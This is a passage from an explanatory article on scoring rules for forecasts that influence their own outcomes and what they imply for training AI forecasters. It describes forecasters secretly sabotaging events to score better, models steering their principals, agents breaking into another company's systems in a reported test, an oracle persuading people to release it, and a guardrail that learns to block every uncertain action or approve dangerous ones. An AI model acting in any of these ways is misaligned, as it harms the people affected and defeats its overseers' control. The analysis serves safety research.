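Oesterheld was not convinced, because joint scoring would require the principal to compare whole distributions of possible outcomes, which could be enormous, and would give forecasters a reason to find actions whose distributions merely look good. Under his scheme, the principal only has to judge the one outcome that occurs and pay accordingly. Hudson thought it safer for a person to see the possible consequences and choose than to let a stated utility function effectively decide.

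Oesterheld's point about the principal's workload seems right. A hospital can more easily say how satisfied it is with a patient's outcome than rank long lists of possible outcomes. But it has to express that satisfaction as a number, which the recommender will try to increase.

Joint scoring has a clearer advantage when the principal doesn't maximise expected utility. Hudson's theorem requires only that the principal can rank all the distributions consistently, so it covers the hospital that would rather toss a coin for its one bed than choose between two patients. Oesterheld acknowledged this difference but didn't think it was very important, because he finds expected utility much more plausible than the alternatives.

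### Estimating the divergence from repeated outcomes

Boeken and colleagues remove G without comparing the forecaster to another one. The principal pays a fixed amount minus an estimate of the divergence between the forecast and the distribution of outcomes that followed it. The expected deduction for an honest forecaster is then zero, however predictable the event is.

They prove that this works whenever a correct forecast exists, however people react to it. If the divergence comes from a strictly proper rule, every forecast that minimizes the expected deduction is correct about all the actions that had some chance of being taken. This doesn't contradict their impossibility theorem, which covers payments based on a single outcome.

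In the petrol example, the false report of 0.233 has a divergence of 0.0028 and the honest report of 0.30 has none, so the honest report now wins. The emergency clinic's forecaster also has no more reason to lie. Its false forecast of 20% has a divergence of 0.01, and its honest forecast has none. (The town is worse off, because the council reacts to the truth by leaving the clinic closed.)

The principal doesn't know the true distribution, or it wouldn't need a forecast. It therefore has to estimate the divergence from outcomes. Suppose the forecast is r and the event happens in a share p̂ of n cases. For the quadratic rule, the estimate is

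(p̂ − r)² − p̂(1 − p̂) / (n − 1)

If a hospital forecasts a 20% chance of death for each of ten similar patients and four die, the squared gap between the forecast and the observed death rate is 0.2², or 0.04. Subtracting the correction of 0.4 × 0.6 / 9, or about 0.027, gives an estimated divergence of about 0.013.

The correction is needed because p̂ differs from the true probability q by chance. This random error adds q(1 − q)/n to the squared gap on average, an amount that is largest when q is 1/2 and zero when q is 0 or 1. Without the correction, the forecaster would again score higher on predictable events.

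With two cases, the estimate equals the forecast's error in one multiplied by its error in the other. The table shows the calculation for a forecast of 0.5 when the true probability is 0.2.

| What happens in the two cases | Probability | Estimated divergence |
|---|---|---|
| The event happens in both | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| It happens in one | 0.32 | −0.25 |
| It happens in neither | 0.64 | 0.25 |

The average is 0.01 − 0.08 + 0.16 = 0.09, which equals (0.2 − 0.5)². Individual estimates can be far off and even negative, but this doesn't affect the incentive of a forecaster who cares only about the average payment. Boeken and colleagues confirmed in simulations with 2 to 46 cases that the corrected estimate is right on average even in small samples. They also give an estimator for numerical outcomes.

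### Where repeated outcomes are available

The method needs at least two cases for every action the principal takes, all drawn from the distribution that the forecast produced. A hospital that uses one forecast for many similar patients can meet this requirement, but a newspaper that forecasts a run on a particular bank sees only one outcome. Last year's outcomes don't help either, because they followed a different forecast.

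The cases must also be independent. If a heatwave endangers all the hospital's patients at once, their outcomes will tend to move together. With two cases whose outcomes have correlation ρ, the average estimate rises from (q − r)² to

(q − r)² + ρq(1 − q)

This follows from multiplying the two errors. The second term is the penalty for unpredictability that the method was supposed to remove. If the cases always have the same outcome, ρ is 1 and the formula becomes the ordinary quadratic penalty.

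Even with many independent cases, the incentive can be weak. The forecaster who ruined the charity appeal by reporting 0 instead of 0.8 would lose only about 0.0006, because publishing the false forecast made it nearly true. In the bank-run example, the forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all correct once published, so all have a divergence of zero. The principal therefore gets an honest forecast but can't influence which of the three the forecaster reports.

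Divergence scoring also gives the forecaster no stake in which plan is chosen. Suppose the principal always takes the most promising plan. A forecaster can understate the better plan's chances so that the principal takes the worse one, and if its forecast for the worse plan is honest, its divergence is still zero. It neither gains nor loses by lying. Under joint scoring, a rival would score better by correcting the lie.

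Randomising over all the actions solves this problem, because every forecast could then be tested. The principal doesn't need to know its chance of taking each action, which the inverse weights of Chen and colleagues require.

### Secret sabotage

Both methods deal with forecasters who influence the world only through their reports. Hudson accepts that forecasters who can also act on the world could make their own predictions more accurate, but adds that predictive models can only predict by default. Neither Hudson nor Boeken and colleagues calculate the score of a forecaster who can also act, but it follows from their formulas.

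Joint scoring under the quadratic rule can reward a forecaster for causing harm. For example, a harmful event has an even chance of happening, and a rival honestly reports 0.5. The forecaster secretly makes the event certain and reports 1. It scores 1 and the rival scores 0.75, so the forecaster receives the difference of 0.25.

A market scoring rule would give the same reward. A rival who doesn't know about the sabotage can't adjust its forecast, so its score is a baseline that the saboteur takes as given. The terms in G no longer cancel, and with three or more outcomes the original impossibility theorem applies in full. If the rival knew about the sabotage, it would report 1 too, and neither would gain. The assumption of equal knowledge therefore has to include the forecasters' knowledge of each other's plans.

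Divergence scoring does better against a well-informed saboteur. A forecaster that knows the chance is 0.5 has an expected deduction of zero for reporting 0.5, and also zero for forcing the event and reporting 1, so it has no reason to do harm. The impossibility theorem doesn't apply because its proof requires the expected payment for a fixed report to be linear in the outcome probabilities, and with repeated cases that function is curved.

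But the forecaster may not know the chance. Suppose it is equally likely to be 0.2 in every case or 0.8 in every case. The forecaster's best report is 0.5, which has a divergence of 0.09 either way. If it secretly forces the event every time and reports 1, the divergence is zero. It gains 0.09 because causing the event lets it know what will happen.

A forecaster who learns something new after reporting can also be tempted to cause harm. Suppose an employee forecast a 0.2 chance of success for each of several similar releases and then finds that all the products are finished. If they ship, the divergence is 0.64, but if the employee spoils them all, it falls to 0.04. Joint scoring gives no such reward if a rival made the same forecast, because the two scores are then equal whatever happens.

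The table compares the gains from sabotage, with any rival making the same honest forecast and knowing nothing of the plan.

| Situation | Ordinary quadratic rule | Joint scoring | Divergence scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the chance is 0.5, forces the event and reports 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Can't tell 0.2 from 0.8, forces the event and reports 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Reported 0.2 for success, finds success certain and causes failure | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

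Even where the values are zero, the forecaster is only indifferent to the harm. To discourage sabotage, the principal would have to add a bonus for good outcomes, which means stating which outcomes it prefers and by how much. Joint scoring was meant to avoid having to state those preferences.

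## What the theorems imply for training AI forecasters

A scoring rule gives a person a reason to be honest by paying them. In machine learning, a training algorithm uses the score to adjust a model, so that forecasts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The theorems still apply if something in this process maximises the expected score and can change the outcome. Developers decide whether these two premises hold through the questions and the algorithm they choose.

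### Questions that have already resolved

In much recent work, developers train language models on questions whose answers are already known. They give the model a question and information from before the event. The model reports a probability, and the training program scores it against what happened. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-32B this way in *Future-as-Label*. Its Brier score improved by 27%, and its calibration error (the gap between the probabilities it states and how often the events happen) fell by half.

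Nothing the model does in this exercise can change the outcome, which is the condition McCarthy assumed. A strictly proper score therefore rewards only accuracy, and the developer doesn't need a bonus, a rival or an audit.

The honest-score function G still matters because a better-informed forecaster expects a higher score, so the score rewards good research if the model can look things up. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let a model search the web, read pages and fetch financial data for more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions. Training improved its calibration by 30–40% and cut its searches from 3.8 to 2.25 per attempt. On 265 test questions, its error score was 0.254, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, a gap that chance could easily produce. It cost about 5% as much.

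A model with search can also get a full score without forecasting, by finding an article written after the event and reporting the answer with certainty. Afifi and colleagues filtered out material published after each question's cutoff date. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), which generates training questions from daily news, also treats such leaks as a known problem with testing forecasters on past events.

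A strictly proper score doesn't guarantee honest forecasts if the training algorithm alters the score before using it. Afifi and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). This method has the model answer the same question several times, then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. In its standard form, GRPO also divides each answer's difference from that average by the spread of the group's scores. *AlphaBet* (2026), another project that trains forecasting agents on event outcomes, cites a finding by Bereket and Leskovec that this division can make models overconfident about chance events.

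Under the quadratic rule, dividing by the spread of a group's scores can remove the incentive to report honestly. Suppose the true probability is 0.7 and the model's answers cluster around it. Raising an answer slightly increases its score at a rate of 0.6 if the event happens and lowers it at a rate of 1.4 if it doesn't. Those unequal rates make 0.7 the best report. But the spread of the group's scores is proportional to the same rates, so dividing by it makes them equal. Training then pushes the answers up 70% of the time and down by the same amount 30% of the time. They drift towards 1, as they would under the improper rule that scores a forecast by the probability it gave to whatever occurred. Leaving out the division restores the proper incentive.

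Forecasts can also drift towards 0% or 100% when training goes on too long, as *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns. One likely reason is that a model can memorise the answer to a resolved question it sees many times. Stopping training early helps, and Afifi and colleagues went through their questions only once.

### Live questions

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains models on events that haven't happened yet. Every day the system draws about 2,000 questions from 72 websites and aims to keep 500. At 20:00 it gives a model questions due to resolve the next day, and the model must search the web at least once before it reports a probability. At 20:30 the next day, the system looks up the outcomes, scores the stored forecasts and updates the model. Three open models became more accurate and better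 calibrated over successive rounds.

Live questions prevent leaks because nobody knows the answer yet, but this also means that someone could still change the outcome. The models in FutureWorld have little opportunity to influence outcomes, since they can only search and report. A developer could give them much more by publishing their forecasts, trading on them, or adding tools that send messages and place orders. The score would then reward actions that make outcomes more predictable. One of FutureWorld's sample questions is whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be between 84 and 85 °F on a given day. Someone in Paris may have settled a similar question by warming a thermometer.

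Han and colleagues also describe a system from UniPat AI that trains on live questions but grades the model's research against a rubric, ignoring the outcome. They object that the reward can then diverge from forecast accuracy. A model may learn to satisfy the rubric without forecasting well, but ignoring the outcome also removes any reward for changing it, much as Chan's salary and audit did.

The main results of these projects concern accuracy, calibration and cost, and none of them tests whether a trained forecaster would influence an outcome if it could. Hudson tested this with small networks, which learned to steer a simulated principal. Hudson deliberately built that incentive into the training, and suggests using real-world data as a next step. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems during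 a test. This is evidence that scored agents can act on the world outside their task, but not that forecasters do.

### Four routes to seeking influence

Hudson lists four ways a model could come to seek influence even if nobody trained it to.

A model may search over several possible forecasts, estimate the score each would get and report the one with the highest estimate. If it can predict how people will react to each forecast, it will select forecasts that make the outcome easier to predict. Developers might build this search into the model, or the model might learn it because it helps answer hard questions.

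Selection among models can have the same effect without any such reasoning. Suppose a developer tests two petrol forecasters on live questions and keeps the one that scores better. One always reports a 0.30 chance of a shortage, and the other always reports 0.233. The dishonest forecaster scores better on average, although neither considers its readers. Customers who choose a forecaster by its track record have the same effect. In the bank-run example, they would favour a forecaster that predicts a run with certainty over one that honestly forecasts calm.

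A model might also start using its forecasts to influence outcomes when it moves from historical questions to live ones. On historical questions, reporting what will probably happen and reporting whatever will score best lead to the same forecasts, so both get the same score. They lead to different forecasts only when a forecast can affect the outcome. Treutlein and Hudson suggest that a model trained on historical data may never learn to optimise outcomes, because doing so wouldn't improve its score. But this training wouldn't reward the model for avoiding such influence either.

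Finally, developers may create powerful models by some process other than gradient descent, which trains most current models through small, repeated corrections. They could not then rely on arguments about what gradient descent rewards.

### Holding the outcome distribution fixed

Gradient descent itself may or may not reward influence. It depends on whether the algorithm takes a forecast's effects into account.

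An algorithm can optimise a forecast together with its effects. In the petrol example, it would choose 0.233, the report r that scores highest when the true probability is f(r). Alternatively, the algorithm can take the outcomes that followed the last forecast as given and find the forecast that would have scored best against them. This method can't settle on 0.233, because publishing 0.233 makes the true probability 0.287, and the best report is then 0.287. It can settle only on a forecast that is still best after its own effects. For a strictly proper rule, that forecast must be a fixed point, which is 0.30 in this example.

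In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Juan Perdomo and colleagues called the first kind of solution performatively optimal and the second performatively stable. They studied what happens when someone keeps retraining a model on data that its earlier versions influenced.

When the forecast is a single probability, retraining replaces each forecast with the probability that forecast produced. Suppose a newspaper first reports a 0.50 chance of a shortage, and the report changes the true chance to 0.34. The newspaper reports 0.34 next, then 0.308, then about 0.302. Each round removes four fifths of the remaining error because the forecast's influence, L, is 0.2. Retraining converges whenever L is below 1.

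Gradient descent makes smaller changes. After each outcome, it moves the forecast slightly in the direction that would have raised the score for that outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the average push on the forecast is

G″(r) · (f(r) − r)

which is zero at a fixed point and, when G″ is positive, nowhere else. An algorithm that also counts the forecast's effects adds a second push, f′(r) · G′(r), which is the readers' reaction multiplied by the forecaster's stake in the event. The table shows both for the petrol example under the quadratic rule.

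| Forecast | Push towards accuracy | Push from influence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | −0.160 | −0.040 | −0.200 |
| 0.30 | 0 | −0.080 | −0.080 |
| 0.233 | +0.107 | −0.107 | 0 |
| 0.10 | +0.320 | −0.160 | +0.160 |

Without the influence column, the forecast comes to rest at 0.30. With it, the forecast keeps falling until it reaches 0.233.

Training in small steps can reach a fixed point even when full retraining does not. Suppose each extra percentage point in a traffic forecast keeps enough drivers at home to lower the chance of a jam by 1.2 points. Each full retraining then overshoots the fixed point by more than the last, but sufficiently small steps converge on it. Neither method helps when no fixed point exists, as in Hudson's hospital with its 70% threshold for extra care.

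### Which algorithms count the effects

Developers may choose between the two kinds of training without realising it. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that training holds outcomes fixed when it calculates how the score for the actual outcome would change with the forecast. Policy-gradient methods instead try various forecasts and reinforce those that score well, even if they do so by changing the outcome. A method that learns to estimate each forecast's score and then picks the forecast with the highest estimate also favours forecasts that score well this way.

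A developer can also reintroduce the effects by accident. Even if each training run holds outcomes fixed, the developer may try many training settings and keep those whose models score best on live questions. That search favours settings that produce influential models.

GRPO is a policy-gradient method, but it compares answers within a group, which changes the incentive on live questions. All of a model's answers to one live question face the same real outcome, so subtracting the group's average score is equivalent to joint scoring between copies of the model, up to a constant factor. If one answer makes the event more predictable, the scores of all the answers rise together and the subtraction cancels the gain. As long as the algorithm doesn't divide by the spread of the scores and the answers stay close together, training moves the forecast toward a fixed point.

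This result follows from the formulas, but no experiment described here confirms it. The method also shares joint scoring's weakness against secret sabotage. An attempt that secretly fixes the outcome outscores attempts made without knowledge of the sabotage, so training reinforces it. If each attempt runs in a separate simulation with its own outcome, the attempts no longer share the effects of one another's forecasts, so the gains from influence don't cancel.

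### Good and bad fixed points

Holding outcomes fixed removes the reward for making them predictable but doesn't add one for making them good. In the bank-run example, if the newspaper's first forecast is 0.59, just below the middle fixed point, repeated retraining slowly lowers it to 0.1, and the bank probably survives. If the first forecast is 0.61, retraining raises it to 0.9, and the bank probably fails. The algorithm is the same in both cases, and both final forecasts are honest.

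Treutlein and Hudson accept this limitation but still prefer such a forecaster to one that optimises its effects, because it reports its true beliefs and doesn't select among fixed points to pursue a goal. They add that finding a fixed point could itself have bad consequences, and that the safest forecasters would predict only things they can't influence.

A group of forecasters can come close to a fixed point even if each one considers how its forecast affects the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues model a market that publishes the weighted average of its traders' forecasts and scores each trader separately. A trader with a small weight can barely change the published forecast, so it gains most by being accurate. If ten equally weighted traders forecast the petrol shortage under the quadratic rule, each does best to report about 0.295, and the true chance is then about 0.299. The error is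 less than half a percentage point, compared with more than five points for a single forecaster. A developer could imitate this by averaging the forecasts of ten separately scored models, but the benefit would disappear if the models learned to coordinate.

Conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen under each possible action, can avoid the problem of outcomes that shift in response to the forecast. If a forecast affects the outcome only through the action people take, new data don't undermine what the model has already learned. Boeken and colleagues show that training on conditional forecasts with proper scoring rules can therefore produce correct forecasts that remain stable under retraining. People still have to take each action often enough for the model to learn about it, and a model that optimised its effects could still steer which action they take.

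### Forecasts that nobody reads

Another approach is to score a forecast only when it can't have influenced anyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed such a scheme for an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. They call it a counterfactual oracle, and it works as follows:

1. The oracle gives its answer without knowing whether anyone will read it.
2. With some small probability, the system hides the answer from everyone. An automatic checker waits for the outcome and pays the oracle a proper score.
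3. Otherwise, the system gives the oracle a reward of zero and shuts it down. Only then do people read the answer.

The oracle earns a score only when nobody reads its answer. The answer then can't affect the outcome, so q is fixed again and the oracle does best by reporting it honestly. If the system hides 1% of answers, the expected reward is a hundredth of an ordinary score, but the best report is the same.

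The oracle therefore forecasts what would happen if nobody heard the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies in this way. Publishing a forecast changed the company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have made 6, a hidden forecast of 6 is correct, but publishing that forecast raises the profit to 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but stayed well above zero on published ones. A published forecast of 10.5 would have come true, but the scheme never rewards it.

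A forecast of what would happen if no one read it is sometimes more useful. City officials who ask about a coming epidemic, for example, want to know what will happen unless they act, and hope to prevent it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point about warnings of future risks. It also proposes a variant in which the forecast is hidden only in the world model that the oracle uses for planning, so real users needn't lose any answers.

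Counterfactual scoring has practical limits. The oracle learns nothing from the answers that people read. The checker must determine the outcome automatically. A question about whether a treatment works is useful only if somebody tries the treatment while the answer is hidden. People also mustn't respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle, because the first oracle might expect them to and would then forecast a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

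The scheme blocks only influence through the answer. An agent that can act while it does its research still gains by secretly making a harmful event certain, because the sabotage works whether or not anyone reads the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke rule this out by assuming that the oracle can affect the world only through its answers. They also assume that it can't manipulate the checker.

Training on resolved questions is close to counterfactual scoring, because nobody could have read the model's forecast before the event. It also rules out sabotage, because the event is over. But a developer who then publishes the model's live forecasts and keeps training on the results loses both protections.

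Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design restricts the oracle to a short list of answers that people believe to be safe. This makes it harder for the oracle to persuade people to release it, but does much less to prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, because even a single number published in a newspaper can start a bank run. They advise against asking such an oracle any question where naming an unlikely outcome could make that outcome likely.

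### Penalties, bonuses and logarithmic loss

Some remedies that work on employees work differently on models. A smaller bonus for accurate forecasts deters an employee from causing harm if doing so risks their job. But halving every score doesn't change the best action for a model that only maximizes its score.

Scaling down the forecasting score does help if the model also faces a fixed penalty for sabotage. Suppose monitoring catches one act of sabotage in ten and deducts 1 point each time. The expected penalty is 0.1, which won't deter a model that gains 0.25 from sabotage. Multiplying the forecasting score by less than 0.4 would reduce the gain to below 0.1, making sabotage a net loss. Raising the penalty above 2.5 points would work equally well, since only the ratio of the gain to the penalty matters. Either way, the developer has to know roughly how often monitoring catches sabotage.

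The choice of scoring rule also matters. Language models first learn to predict text by minimising logarithmic loss, which is the logarithmic rule with its sign reversed. This creates no incentive for sabotage when the text already exists. But when the rule scores forecasts of events that are still undecided, a model that has called an event almost impossible has a strong reason to prevent it, because the rule's penalties are unlimited.

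A bonus for good outcomes has no effect when a model trains on resolved questions. The outcome is already fixed, so the bonus adds the same amount to the score of every possible forecast and doesn't favor one over another. The bonus also cancels on live questions if the algorithm compares several answers with one another and scores them all against the same outcome. So a developer can't teach a model to prefer good outcomes by adding a bonus to these forms of training.

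When a bonus does work, it rewards the model for pursuing the developer's stated utility, including any mistakes in it. This may be acceptable for a narrow task with two outcomes, such as keeping a machine running, but it poorly suits a developer who wanted a forecaster in order to avoid giving an AI system goals.

### Predictors without goals

In the 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed that developers build predictors that have no goals. Their design, called Scientist AI, has one part that generates theories to explain data and another that uses the theories to answer questions. Both parts track their uncertainty. Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to develop the idea.

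The theorems wouldn't apply to a system that works out how probable something is and reports the answer, because it wouldn't choose its reports to maximise a score. People might still react to the answer, so its users would have to decide whether they wanted a fixed point, which is a probability that is still correct after people react to it, or the probability if nobody read the forecast.

A developer can't tell from good scores on resolved questions whether training has produced a model that only predicts or one that pursues accuracy as a goal. Both can give the same answer to every one of those questions.

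The difference would matter for a guardrail that estimates whether another AI system's proposed action would cause harm, which is one of the uses Bengio and colleagues suggest. Suppose the guardrail blocks any action whose estimated chance of harm is above 5%, and blocked actions go unscored because nobody sees what they would have done. If the developer trains it with the Brier score, which is never positive, a guardrail that maximises its expected score will put the chance of harm above 5% for every uncertain action. This is because even an honest forecast of such an action has a negative expected score, while blocking the action loses no points.

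Adding 1 to every score normally doesn't change incentives, but here it reverses them because blocked actions aren't scored. If an action has a 50% chance of causing harm, an honest report blocks it and earns nothing. Reporting 5% lets the action through and earns about 0.55 on average. A guardrail trained this way would therefore learn to approve dangerous actions.
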